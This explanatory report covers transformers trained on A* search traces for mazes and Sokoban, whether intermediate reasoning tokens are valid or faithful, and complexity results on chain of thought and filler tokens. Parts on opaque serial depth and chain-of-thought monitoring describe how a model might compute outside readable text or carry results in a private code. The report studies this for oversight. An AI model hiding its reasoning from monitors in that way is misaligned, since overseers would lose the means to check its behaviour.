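# Training transformers on search traces, and whether intermediate reasoning tokens carry meaning

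## Search, search traces and the different things "meaning" can be

A search trace is a sequence of symbols that records, in order, the operations of a search algorithm on one problem. Researchers have trained transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, to write out such a trace for a maze or puzzle before giving the solution. These models often solve more problems than models trained on problems and solutions alone. In *Beyond A∗*, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) used traces of A∗, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, and called the model they developed from them Searchformer. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) paired each training maze with a trace from a different maze, and their models still did about as well. This result casts doubt on the obvious explanation for the benefit, that a model learns to search by copying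 the steps of a search.

Reasoning models are language models trained to write long intermediate text before they answer. They have led recent advances in planning, and many researchers explain the gains by saying that the models try out options, check them and back out of dead ends, as the text appears to show. If the text does not correspond to the computation behind the answer, that explanation loses its main evidence, and so do proposals to monitor the text for signs of unsafe behaviour.

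Large reasoning models are poorly suited to testing whether intermediate tokens carry meaning. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that the models' intermediate text runs to dozens of pages of ambiguous natural language, and that outsiders cannot inspect the training data. Mazes are small and artificial, but a program can check every step a model writes about them.

### How a transformer writes, and how it learns to

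A transformer works with tokens, the items of a fixed vocabulary. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word. In the maze experiments, it is a number or a word such as "wall", and Valmeekam and colleagues use a vocabulary of 944 tokens. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an operation called attention lets the vector at one position take in information from the vectors at other positions. The last layer gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

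To generate text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again on the longer sequence, until it draws a token that marks the end. If *x* is the problem and *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the tokens of the response, the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on *x* and on all the tokens before it. The program never erases a token, so each token of a trace is available as input when the network computes every later token, including the tokens of the plan. The network may not use the trace tokens, however, and much of the dispute is about whether it does.

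Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. Both maze studies started from random weights and used no natural-language data. Each training example is a complete sequence consisting of a problem followed by either a trace and a plan or a plan alone. At each position of the response, the network predicts the next token from the true tokens before it. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true next token, so a probability of 0.99 gives a penalty of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty. A solution-only model learns from problems and plans only, while a correct-trace model learns from problems, their own correct traces and their plans.

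The penalty depends only on how well the network predicts the next token, not on whether each step is legal or whether the plan follows from the trace. The network could lower it by executing the algorithm, but also by using statistical regularities that happen to hold across the training mazes. In addition, the network always continues from a correct beginning during training, whereas at test time it continues from its own output, including any mistakes.

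Outcome-based reinforcement learning usually comes after training on examples. The model writes its own responses to a problem, a checker looks only at the final answer, and the model's weights are adjusted to make responses with correct answers more likely. One common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples several responses to the same problem and favours those that score above the group's average; Valmeekam and colleagues used groups of 16. The adjustment applies to the whole response, including the intermediate tokens, although their content doesn't affect the reward. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its model R1-Zero this way, and Valmeekam and colleagues note that a wrong trace ending in a correct answer gets the same credit as a correct trace. They discuss this alongside the best-known observation in DeepSeek's paper on its R1 models, an "aha" in the middle of a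 response that DeepSeek presented as a moment of sudden realisation. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, such a phrase may or may not accurately describe the model's computation.

### A∗ on a three-by-three maze

A∗ looks for the shortest route from a start to a goal through a set of connected states. In a maze, the states are the cells that are not walls, and each move to a neighbouring cell (up, down, left or right) adds one to the route's length. The algorithm keeps cells it has reached but not yet explored from in an open list, which Lehnert and colleagues call the frontier. It moves cells to a closed list once it has finished with them.

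For each cell *n* the algorithm computes

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*),

where *g*(*n*) is the cost of the best route found so far from the start to *n*, and *h*(*n*), the heuristic, is an estimate of the cost still to come. The maze studies use the Manhattan heuristic, *h*(*n*) = |*x*ₙ − *x*_goal| + |*y*ₙ − *y*_goal|, the number of moves that would remain if there were no walls.

The procedure starts with only the start cell on the open list. It moves the open cell with the lowest *f* to the closed list. If that cell is the goal, the search ends. Otherwise the algorithm computes *g* and *h* for each neighbouring cell that is not a wall and adds the neighbour to the open list, recording the current cell as its parent. It skips any neighbour it has already reached at equal or lower cost. Then it repeats from the open cell that now has the lowest *f*. Once the goal is closed, following the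 parents back to the start gives the plan.

The plan is a shortest path if the heuristic is consistent, which means that *h* is zero at the goal and no move lowers the estimate by more than the cost of the move. Formally, *h*(*n*) ≤ *c*(*n*, *n*′) + *h*(*n*′) for every cell *n* and neighbour *n*′, where *c*(*n*, *n*′) is the cost of moving between them. The Manhattan heuristic satisfies this inequality because a move changes one coordinate by one, and so changes the estimate by exactly one.

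To see why this is enough, suppose A∗ is about to close a cell *n* that it reached by a route that did not have the lowest cost. Let *m* be the first cell on a lowest-cost route to *n* that A∗ has not yet closed. Then *m* is on the open list, and its recorded cost is already the lowest possible, because the cells before it on the route were closed at their lowest costs. Applying the consistency condition to each move from *m* to *n* shows that *f*(*m*) is at most the lowest cost of reaching *n* plus *h*(*n*). This is less than *f*(*n*), which includes the higher cost of the route A∗ actually took. A∗ would therefore have closed *m* before *n*, which contradicts the supposition. So every cell, including the goal, has its lowest cost when A∗ closes it.

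Lehnert and colleagues illustrate their trace format with a maze of nine cells. The start is (0,2), the goal is (1,0), and there are walls at (1,2) and (2,0).

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2 | start | wall | free |
| y = 1 | free | free | free |
| y = 0 | free | goal | wall |

The problem statement lists these four facts as tokens: "start 0 2", "goal 1 0", "wall 1 2", "wall 2 0". The trace then has one line for each change to the two lists. A line starting with "create" puts a cell on the open list, and a line starting with "close" moves it to the closed list. Each line then gives the cell's two coordinates and two cost tokens, *g* and then *h*. Each cost token has the letter "c" in front to distinguish it from a coordinate. *Dualformer* (Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that trained models on shortened traces, uses the same format and toy maze.

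| Line of the trace | *f* | Open list afterwards | Closed list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | 3 | (0,2) | empty |
| close 0 2 c0 c3 | 3 | empty | (0,2) |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | 3 | (0,1) | (0,2) |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | 3 | empty | (0,2), (0,1) |
| create 0 0 c2 c1 | 3 | (0,0) | (0,2), (0,1) |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | 3 | (0,0), (1,1) | (0,2), (0,1) |
| close 0 0 c2 c1 | 3 | (1,1) | (0,2), (0,1), (0,0) |
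| create 1 0 c3 c0 | 3 | (1,1), (1,0) | (0,2), (0,1), (0,0) |
| close 1 0 c3 c0 | 3 | (1,1) | (0,2), (0,1), (0,0), (1,0) |

The start cell, (0,2), is three moves from the goal, (1,0), if one ignores walls, hence "c0 c3". Its neighbour (1,2) is a wall, so the algorithm can create only (0,1). From there it creates (0,0) and (1,1), each two moves from the start and one from the goal. They tie at *f* = 3, and the algorithm closes (0,0). It then creates the goal cell, which ties with (1,1), and closes the goal. Tracing parents back from the goal gives (0,0), (0,1) and then the start, so the response ends with the path in forward order, "plan 0 2", "plan 0 1", "plan 0 0", "plan 1 0". The cell (1,1) stays on the open list, unexplored.

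Going through (1,1) would have been just as short. Lehnert and colleagues also used a non-deterministic version of A∗, which breaks ties at random and shuffles the order in which it creates neighbours. On this maze, that version can produce twelve different traces and two different plans, all correct. So even a nine-cell maze has no single right trace for a model to reproduce, unless the researchers fix the tie-breaking rule.

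### Sokoban

Sokoban is the harder of the two test problems. A worker moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls, boxes and marked cells called docks, and has to get every box onto a dock. The worker can push a box one cell by walking into it if the cell beyond is free, but cannot pull boxes. A plan is optimal if it takes the fewest possible steps.

Planning is necessary because the worker cannot pull boxes, so some moves cannot be undone, whereas a wrong step in a maze can be reversed by walking back. To push a box away from a wall, the worker would have to stand where the wall is. A box against a wall can therefore slide along it but never leave it, and a box in a corner cannot move again. If that corner has no dock, the puzzle can no longer be solved, though this may not become apparent until many moves later.

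A state in Sokoban includes the positions of all the boxes as well as the worker's. Lehnert and colleagues generated puzzles on a 7×7 grid with two boxes, two docks and two extra wall cells. If the outer ring is wall, as is usual, 23 cells remain free, and the worker and two interchangeable boxes can occupy them in 23 × 231 = 5,313 ways. Their largest mazes, at 30×30, have at most about 630 states, one for each free cell. The Sokoban heuristic matches each box with its closest dock and adds up the Manhattan distances. It ignores the worker's walking between pushes, so it often badly underestimates the number of moves left, and A∗ then explores many states that are not part of the solution.

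### Four questions about a written trace

Anyone who calls a trace meaningful may be making one of several claims, and evidence for one can leave the others wide open.

The simplest claim is that writing a trace leads to better plans. Researchers test it by training a solution-only model and a correct-trace model on the same problems and comparing their plan accuracy, the share of test problems for which the final plan is legal and reaches the goal. They test separately whether the plan is also a shortest one. A gain in accuracy shows that the traces helped, but not why. The content of the steps might be responsible, or the network might benefit from having many extra positions at which to compute, whatever those positions contain.

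A trace may also be valid or invalid for the problem at hand. Valmeekam and colleagues wrote a program that replays a trace on its own open and closed lists and rejects it if it finds an illegal operation: a line it cannot parse, a wall cell, a new cell that does not border the last closed one, or the closing of a cell that is already closed or was never on the open list. It also rejects a trace that never closes the goal, or one whose parents yield a different plan from the one the model wrote. A single bad line among a thousand is enough to reject the whole trace. However, the errors they list do not include closing a cell other than the one with the lowest *f*, so a trace could apparently pass without following the order of preference that defines A∗.

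A response can easily combine a correct plan with an invalid trace. In the first version of Lehnert and colleagues' paper, a figure pairs the nine-cell maze with a trace that includes a "create" line for (1,2), which the problem statement lists as a wall. The plan beneath it runs through (0,1) and (1,1) to the goal, and is legal and as short as possible, so a plan checker would accept the response, but the validator would reject it. The wall error looks like a slip in preparing the figure, and the current version has the trace tabulated above. A response can also be invalid when every line of its trace is legal. If a model wrote the nine lines of the table and then gave the plan through (1,1), the plan would be correct, but the validator would reject the response because the trace leads to the plan through (0,0).

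Neither check shows whether the plan depends causally on the trace. To test that, an experimenter could stop the model just after it has created (0,0) and (1,1), write "close 1 1 c2 c1" instead of "close 0 0 c2 c1", and let it continue. If the plan now goes through (1,1), the content of the trace influenced it. If the plan still goes through (0,0), the edit made no difference, and the model probably took its route from the problem statement. Both plans are perfect, so plan accuracy would be the same in either case. If replacing the entire trace with a row of dots ruined the plan, that would be only weak evidence that the original content mattered, because the model might have failed merely because it had never seen dots in training.

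The remaining question is faithfulness: whether the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. A network could find a route before writing anything, by working backwards as it processes the maze description: the goal borders (0,0) and (1,1), both of those border (0,1), and (0,1) borders the start. It could then write the nine lines because training made them likely, and copy the plan from them. The plan would be correct, the trace would be valid, and editing the trace would change the plan. But the trace would be unfaithful, because it describes a forward search that compared costs, and no such search found the route. An invalid trace can also be faithful. If a network misrepresents (1,2) as a free cell, searches through it and writes down what it did, the trace accurately reports a mistaken computation. Researchers have to examine the network's internal vectors to determine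 faithfulness, because the text alone doesn't show which computation produced the answer.

Valmeekam and colleagues are mainly concerned with what they call end-user semantics, or whether a person who reads "close 0 1" as an operation of A∗ on this maze reads it correctly. They reason that if intermediate tokens had this kind of meaning, correct plans would always come from valid traces and valid traces would always lead to correct plans. This standard is demanding, because a model that went wrong on one line, recovered, and made real use of the rest would still fail it. Their conclusion is narrower than the phrase "reasonless intermediate tokens" in their subtitle suggests. They hold that intermediate tokens need not have a meaning that a reader can rely on, but they allow that the tokens may have some interpretation in terms of the network's internal mechanisms. Their maze experiments measure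 accuracy and validity directly, while any conclusions about causal dependence and faithfulness have to be inferred from the results.

### What would count as search

Whether a model searches is another separate question, since a search could take place in the written tokens, in the network's internal vectors, or partly in each. As a working definition, genuine search is a computation that generates alternative states of the problem, keeps track of them, and takes its answer from what it finds. A∗ on the nine-cell maze qualifies because it generates (0,0) and (1,1), keeps both on the open list, and reads the plan off the parents it has recorded. The definition does not require A∗, a shortest path, or a readable trace.

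It does exclude some computations that succeed. For example, on the nine-cell maze, the rule "go down until level with the goal, then straight across" gives (0,2), (0,1), (0,0), (1,0), the same plan that A∗ returns, without considering any alternatives. A model that had learned this rule could write the full A∗ trace first and still not be searching, if its plan came from the rule. On a larger maze, the rule would fail at the first wall in its path, so testing could reveal that the model was using it, provided that the test mazes include such walls.

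## What extra tokens can do for a transformer in theory

Traces might help merely by giving the network extra positions at which to compute. How much of the benefit this could explain depends on what a transformer can do with no intermediate tokens, and on whether a token without content adds the same kind of computation as one that records a result. Complexity theorists have fairly exact answers to both questions, but their theorems concern idealised transformers and problems that grow without limit, whereas the maze experiments use grids of a fixed size.

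### Why the number of layers limits an immediate answer

A transformer processes all the positions of its input in parallel, one layer at a time. A vector in layer 5 depends on vectors in layer 4, which depend on vectors in layer 3, and so on down to the input. So within one run of the network, a chain of dependent steps can't pass through more layers than the network has. A longer problem adds vectors to each layer but doesn't add layers, so a 24-layer network uses the same 24 layers whether a maze has nine cells or 900.

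Writing a token gets around this limit. Information inside the network only moves up through the layers, so the last layer's result at one position can reach the first layer at the next position only through the written token, which becomes part of the input. Each new token lets a computation pass through all the layers again. After 1,000 tokens, a 24-layer network could have run a computation through up to 24,000 layers in sequence.

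In the 944-token vocabulary that Valmeekam and colleagues used, one token carries at most log₂ 944, or about 9.9, bits of information. Intermediate results that take more bits than this have to be spread over many tokens, as they are in an A∗ trace. Once the network has written "close 0 1 c1 c2", it can look up the cost of reaching (0,1) later instead of recomputing it.

### What written steps add

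Researchers use Boolean circuits to make the comparison precise. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of gates, each of which computes one bit from its inputs. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth corresponds to the time the circuit would take if every gate had its own processor.

The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with constant depth, however long the input. The number of gates can grow with the input length *n*, but no faster than a polynomial such as *n*² or *n*³. A gate can take any number of inputs, and some gates output the majority vote of their inputs. Addition modulo a fixed number is in TC⁰.

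A transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers without writing intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that essentially all known results for such transformers place them inside this class. If some widely held conjectures are true, TC⁰ excludes directed graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether any path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. The same conjectures imply that TC⁰ excludes some tasks that a finite automaton can do. A finite automaton is a machine that reads symbols one at a time and updates a state drawn from a fixed set.

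*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the limit changes as the model writes more intermediate text, usually called a "chain of thought", before answering. If the number of steps is proportional to *n*, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton. If it grows as *n*², a transformer can decide directed connectivity. If it can be any polynomial in *n*, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

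The proof has the transformer simulate a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved in one step. One attention operation adds up the recorded movements to compute the machine's current position on the tape. Another retrieves the symbol at that position by looking up the last time the machine wrote there. Simulating *t* steps of the machine therefore takes *t* tokens.

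Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, under the more realistic assumption that numbers are rounded to a fixed number of bits. Without written steps, such transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits lack majority gates. Writing *T* steps lets them compute anything a circuit of *T* gates can.

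Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks. Modular addition was easy without written steps, and one layer was enough for the simplest case. Researchers conjecture that the other three tasks (composing permutations, squaring a number repeatedly and evaluating a circuit) need serial computation. On these, transformers without written steps either failed or needed a great many layers, while those with written steps succeeded once the number of layers passed a small threshold.

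In both constructions, the content of the tokens is essential, because later steps use the information that earlier steps recorded. But the proofs don't require that people be able to read it. A code that only the network could interpret would work as well as an A∗ trace, provided that the network used it consistently.

### Filler tokens

A row of dots, by contrast, is the same for every problem, so it cannot carry results from the last layer back to the first. The dots do add positions, and the vectors at these positions can hold intermediate results in every layer. Adding 100 dots lets the network compute at 100 more positions in parallel, but the number of layers still limits how many steps can each depend on the one before.

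Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that a fixed-depth transformer with polynomially many blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Earlier work had shown that it could not go beyond TC⁰, but whether it could solve everything in the class was an open question. In their construction, each blank token stands for one combination of input positions. For example, to check whether any three inputs have some property, the network uses *n*³ blank tokens, one for each triple, and tests all the triples at once. To get beyond TC⁰, Merrill and Sabharwal had to add depth by running a block of layers repeatedly. If the number of repetitions grows with log *n*, the padded transformer can also decide connectivity.

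| Tokens between problem and answer | What a transformer of fixed depth can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| polynomially many filler tokens | exactly TC⁰ |
| about log *n* written steps | still only problems in TC⁰ |
| about *n* written steps | everything a finite automaton can do, and more |
| polynomially many written steps | exactly P |

The theorems for written steps assume slightly idealised attention and small changes to the standard architecture. They prove only that suitable weights exist, and training might never find them.

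Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested whether a network can learn to use dots. They trained a small four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on a task called 3SUM. The input is a list of short digit strings, and the model has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries and keeping only the last digit of each sum. For the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the answer is yes, because the first digits of the last three strings add up to 10, and so do the second digits.

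Dots suit this task because the work divides into independent parts. The vector at one dot can hold the sum of 75 and 22, which is 97, while other dots hold the sums of the other pairs. In the next layer, each dot can check whether a third string cancels its sum, as 13 cancels 97. The final position then checks whether any dot found a match. The procedure takes a few layers, however many pairs there are.

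With six strings of three digits each, the model learned the task with or without dots. With twelve, it reached 100% accuracy with dots and 66% without, even though Pfau and colleagues trained the model without dots for five times as long. They describe the 66% as near-random. To test whether the vectors at the dots held useful results, they froze all but the last attention layer of a trained model and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of them.

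In an easier task, the model had to count pairs of strings that add up to zero. The researchers had shifted all the digits by amounts that only the last input token identified. The best of five runs reached 93.6% accuracy with filler tokens, 78.7% with no intermediate tokens and 95.1% with written steps.

The model learned to use dots only when it was also trained on suitable written steps. In the successful 3SUM runs, half of the training examples contained dots and the other half contained the pair sums written out, which showed the model a parallel method. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than with no dots. They also tried written steps in which each calculation depended on an earlier result, as human reasoning often does. In eight of nine runs, this training did not help the model use dots. The model in the other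 run scored above 95%, but it did nearly as well with a tenth of the dots, so it made little use of them.

Pfau and colleagues cite tests in which filler did not improve the scores of two commercial models of the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that filler helped two newer models, both large and open-weight. Each prompt had filler between the question and the answer, and included five examples that also contained filler. On a task that involves adding two recalled facts, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On a two-step question about the position of a letter, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70%.

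Filler placed before the question did not help. This is expected if the benefit comes from computation at the extra positions, because a position can only take in information from earlier ones, so computation at positions before the question cannot use the question. The gains are modest and the tasks have only a few steps, so the results fit the theory that filler adds room for parallel computation. They do show that large models can use meaningless tokens without the special training that the small model needed.

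### Ten rounds for 900 cells

Even if connectivity lies outside TC⁰, meaningless tokens might still help with a 30×30 maze, because the theorem concerns mazes of unlimited size. A rough calculation, made for this report and not taken from the papers, shows why.

Let *R*₀(*i*, *j*) be true if cells *i* and *j* are the same or if one can move directly from one to the other. Then define, for each round *k*,

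*R*ₖ₊₁(*i*, *j*) is true if some cell *m* has both *R*ₖ(*i*, *m*) and *R*ₖ(*m*, *j*).

The rule joins two known routes at a midpoint, so each round doubles the maximum route length that the relation covers. After *k* rounds, it covers every route of up to 2ᵏ moves. A shortest path among 900 cells never visits a cell twice, so it has at most 899 moves. Nine rounds cover 512 moves and ten cover 1,024, so ten rounds are enough. Spreading outwards from the start one move at a time could take 899 rounds.

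The maze models of Valmeekam and colleagues use the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, with a reduced vocabulary. That architecture has 24 layers, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). Valmeekam and colleagues do not state how many layers their version has, but it presumably also has 24, since the only architectural change they describe is to the vocabulary. Ten rounds is fewer than 24 layers, so the number of dependent steps alone does not rule out that such a network could determine reachability before it writes anything.

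This falls well short of showing that the network could decide reachability. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) gives an explicit construction that decides connectivity by repeated doubling. It needs two layers per round and 18 more for bookkeeping, or 38 layers for 900 cells. With 24 layers, it handles graphs of only eight points. It also needs *n*³ padding tokens, one for each combination of two endpoints and a midpoint, which is 729 million for 900 cells. The maze models have room for 32,000. A smaller construction may exist, since one vector can store many facts at once, but the papers do not give one for this network. Reachability is also only a yes-or-no question, while a model that writes a plan must find the route too.

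Fewer rounds probably aren't enough for mazes in general. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) relates transformers to a standard model of computation on many machines. In that model, all known methods for checking connectivity in sparse graphs appear to need a number of rounds that grows with log *n*, and researchers conjecture that no method can do better.

Even if suitable weights exist, training may not find them, though in one case it came close. Merrill and Sabharwal trained networks of 6 to 24 layers to track the combined effect of a sequence of permutations of five objects. Like routes, permutations can be combined in pairs, so about log *n* rounds are enough. The networks needed about 4.8 more layers for each doubling of the sequence length they could handle, compared with 4 to 8 in the theoretical constructions. With the number of layers fixed at six,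 doubling the width let the networks handle only about seven more permutations.

This close match came from a task with 100 million training sequences and a correct label at every position. Learning connectivity itself depends on having the right training data, according to *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity, But Only with the Right Data* (2025), which also cites experiments in which larger graphs made the task harder for transformers to learn. The solution-only model that Valmeekam and colleagues trained on mazes solved only about one in ten test mazes from the same generator. Training on plans alone therefore did not teach that network a reliable method, even if its layers could have expressed one.

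### Opaque serial depth

The same reasoning matters for monitoring a model by reading what it writes. If a task needs more dependent steps than the layers provide, some of the work has to pass through the text. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantified this argument using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can perform without passing through an intermediate step that people can interpret. They treat every token of an ordinary language model as interpretable, so the measure covers the work between one token and the next.

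Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure depth by counting elementary operations on numbers, such as additions and multiplications, which avoids arguments about what counts as a layer. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because one can add them in pairs, then add the four results in pairs, then add the last two. Formally, the depth of a computation is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody can find that circuit in practice, so the researchers calculate upper bounds on the depth from the circuits that existing networks form.

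For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds on depth range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Depth here is measured in elementary operations, which are much smaller than steps of reasoning, and a model need not use all of it. For the smallest model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens in the sequence. Lengthening a sequence from 1,024 tokens to 32,768 by adding dots would give the model much more room to compute, but would raise the bound only from 4,450 to 4,490, less than 1%.

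The result depends heavily on which steps count as interpretable. If a model's tokens carried results forward in a private code, the whole trace would be one opaque computation, and the depth would grow roughly in proportion to the trace's length. DiffusionGemma, for example, generates text over several rounds of revision. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that DiffusionGemma's bound is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people cannot interpret the intermediate rounds, but only 1.1 times if they can.

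Brown-Cohen and colleagues have no formal test of interpretability. They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the tokens, and whether training pushed the tokens towards human language. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes a related measure, opaque serial depth, in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). It can be determined before training begins, and it has grown slowly across open-weight models in recent years. By design, ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change it, so it would stay the same even if a model kept using familiar words but those words lost their usual meaning. A low opaque serial depth is a reason to expect that hard reasoning passes through the tokens, but it cannot show that the tokens mean what they appear to mean.

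### Where meaningless tokens should and should not help

The theory predicts that meaningless tokens could raise accuracy on problems that split into parts a network can handle in parallel within its layers, because the extra tokens give it more room to compute. They should not help when each step needs the result of the one before and there are more such steps than the layers can accommodate. In that case, only tokens that carry results forward should help.

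Many problems fall between these extremes. Li and colleagues describe composing permutations as inherently serial, but combining them repeatedly in pairs takes only about log *n* rounds, and a deep enough network can fit that many at moderate lengths. Solving a maze can be shortened in a similar way. But most complexity theorists believe that evaluating a circuit has no comparable shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the same applies to planning in Markov decision processes, where actions have partly random outcomes.

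The space needed can be as much of an obstacle as the number of rounds, as in Sokoban. By the author's arithmetic, a 7×7 puzzle with two boxes has 5,313 states and would take 13 rounds of doubling. With four boxes, it would have 168,245 states and take only 18 rounds, but the relation would cover about 28 billion pairs of states.

The prediction fits the broad pattern of the experiments, in which traces from unrelated problems preserved most of the benefit in mazes but not in arithmetic word problems. It would explain the difference only if the word problems need more dependent steps than the models' layers provide. Swapped traces also differ from dots because the model chooses the tokens itself. Its choices could depend on the maze and carry information about it, in which case the theorem on padding would not apply. Training on randomly swapped traces does not reward such a dependence, although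 later reinforcement learning might. An experimenter could test for it by replacing the model's trace, just before the model starts on the plan, with one chosen without regard to the maze. If plan accuracy stayed the same, the tokens would be serving as filler.

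## Training on A* traces: Searchformer in mazes and Sokoban

Much of the later work on search traces borrows its trace format, mazes or baseline models from Lehnert and colleagues at Meta. They wanted transformers that plan better, and they judged success almost entirely by the plans the models produced.

Each of Lehnert and colleagues' models has an encoder, which turns the whole problem into vectors, and a decoder, which writes the response token by token with access to those vectors throughout. They adapted this structure from Google's language model T5. Their smallest model has 15 million parameters (weights), with six layers each in the encoder and decoder. The largest, which they used only for Sokoban, has about 750 million parameters and 16 layers in each part.

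The training data consists of randomly generated problems solved with A∗, each written out in two versions, one with the trace and one without. In the mazes, walls fill 30% to 50% of the cells, and the shortest path has at least as many moves as the maze has rows. No maze occurs twice, and no test maze appears in the training data. Training consisted of 400,000 updates on 16 examples each, enough to go through 100,000 mazes 64 times.

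On average, a response with a trace is more than ten times as long as the plan alone, so fewer than a tenth of the tokens that a correct-trace model is trained to predict belong to the plan. A solution-only model is trained to predict only the plan. The correct-trace model also has many more chances to make a mistake before it reaches the plan. Lehnert and colleagues were surprised that it still did better than the solution-only model.

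### Two scoring rules

The paper scores the models in two ways, depending on which version of A∗ produced the training data. Deterministic A∗ always breaks ties the same way, so each maze has exactly one right response. Under the exact-match rule, a model's response counts only if every token matches A∗'s output. This is a strict test for long traces, because a model that made independent errors would have to get about 99.993% of its tokens right to pass on 90% of 1,500-token responses.

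The rule disadvantages solution-only models for a different reason. Many mazes have several shortest paths, and a solution-only model has to give the one that A∗ returns, which depends on how A∗ broke ties during a search that the model is never shown. On the nine-cell maze, the route through (1,1) would count as wrong although it is just as short.

Lehnert and colleagues scored models trained on non-deterministic A∗ with a more lenient rule, which they call any-optimal-64. They drew 64 responses to each problem and counted it as solved if at least one response gave a legal plan of the shortest possible length. A response from a correct-trace model had to contain a trace followed by a plan, but the content of the trace did not affect the score.

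If each response has a probability *p* of containing a shortest plan, and the responses are independent, the probability of success under this rule is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁶⁴.

A model that finds the shortest plan with probability *p* = 0.05 on each try has a 96% chance of finding it at least once in 64 tries, so it can score almost as well as a model that finds it every time. Even with *p* = 0.01, the chance is 47%. The rule also favours models whose responses vary, because a model that writes the same plan 64 times has only one real chance.

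A user could achieve this score by using a program to check which of the 64 plans are legal and keeping the shortest legal one, which will be optimal if any of the 64 is. But the score does not measure how often a single response succeeds, which matters more for deciding whether a model has learned a dependable method.

### Mazes

Lehnert and colleagues first compared the models on 30×30 mazes under the exact-match rule. With 100,000 training mazes or fewer, the solution-only models' accuracy dropped sharply, while the correct-trace models' accuracy stayed relatively high. The smallest correct-trace model, with 15 million parameters, clearly beat a solution-only model with 175 million. Given enough training mazes, the solution-only model caught up with the weakest correct-trace model.

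A correct-trace response that passes the exact-match test contains a complete and correct run of A∗, so these successes show that a small transformer can learn to write valid traces, at least for mazes that resemble its training data. Lehnert and colleagues did not apply the test to models trained on non-deterministic traces, which include all of their Sokoban models.

The results on non-deterministic data followed the same pattern under the lenient rule. Model size affected the correct-trace models only with the smallest training set, of 50,000 mazes. Adding parameters barely helped the solution-only models when training mazes were scarce.

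The advantage of traces also grew with the size of the maze. The solution-only model came close to the correct-trace models on 10×10 mazes, but its accuracy fell rapidly on larger ones. Su and colleagues later measured this on 1,000 test mazes of each size, using models with 15 million parameters and 100,000 training examples. They applied both the one-in-64 rule and a stricter one that requires at least three shortest plans among the 64.

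| Maze | Solution-only: at least 1 / at least 3 of 64 plans optimal | Correct-trace: at least 1 / at least 3 of 64 plans optimal | Average length of trace, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15×15 | 72.0% / 68.9% | 94.6% / 90.1% | 495 |
| 20×20 | 56.3% / 52.0% | 98.3% / 95.5% | 851 |
| 25×25 | 39.7% / 34.7% | 95.2% / 85.7% | 1,208 |
| 30×30 | 30.0% / 26.0% | 93.3% / 82.4% | 1,538 |

The lenient rule inflates the correct-trace model's score. On 30×30 mazes, the score drops by 10.9 points under the stricter rule, because on about one maze in nine the model found a shortest path only once or twice in 64 attempts. The model still leads the solution-only model by 56 points, which is far too much for the scoring rule to explain.

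Small differences in these results are less trustworthy. Su and colleagues report that the correct-trace model produced three or more optimal plans on 95.5% of 20×20 mazes but three or more legal plans on only 93.0%. Every optimal plan is legal, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

Lehnert and colleagues argue that a model trained on correct traces does better because it can compute as the problem requires and build a chain of reasoning that leads to the plan. They say a solution-only model has to rely on direct correlations between problems and plans, many of which are spurious. This may be right, but their experiment does not isolate this cause, because adding a trace changes several things at once.

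Besides adding positions and a place to store intermediate results, a trace gives the network far more to learn from. A plan covers one route through a maze, whereas a trace identifies many free cells and gives their distances from the start. Learning to predict all this could teach a network how mazes are laid out, which could improve its plans even if it made little use of the trace at test time. The benefit would be greatest when training mazes are scarce, which is where Lehnert and colleagues found the largest advantage.

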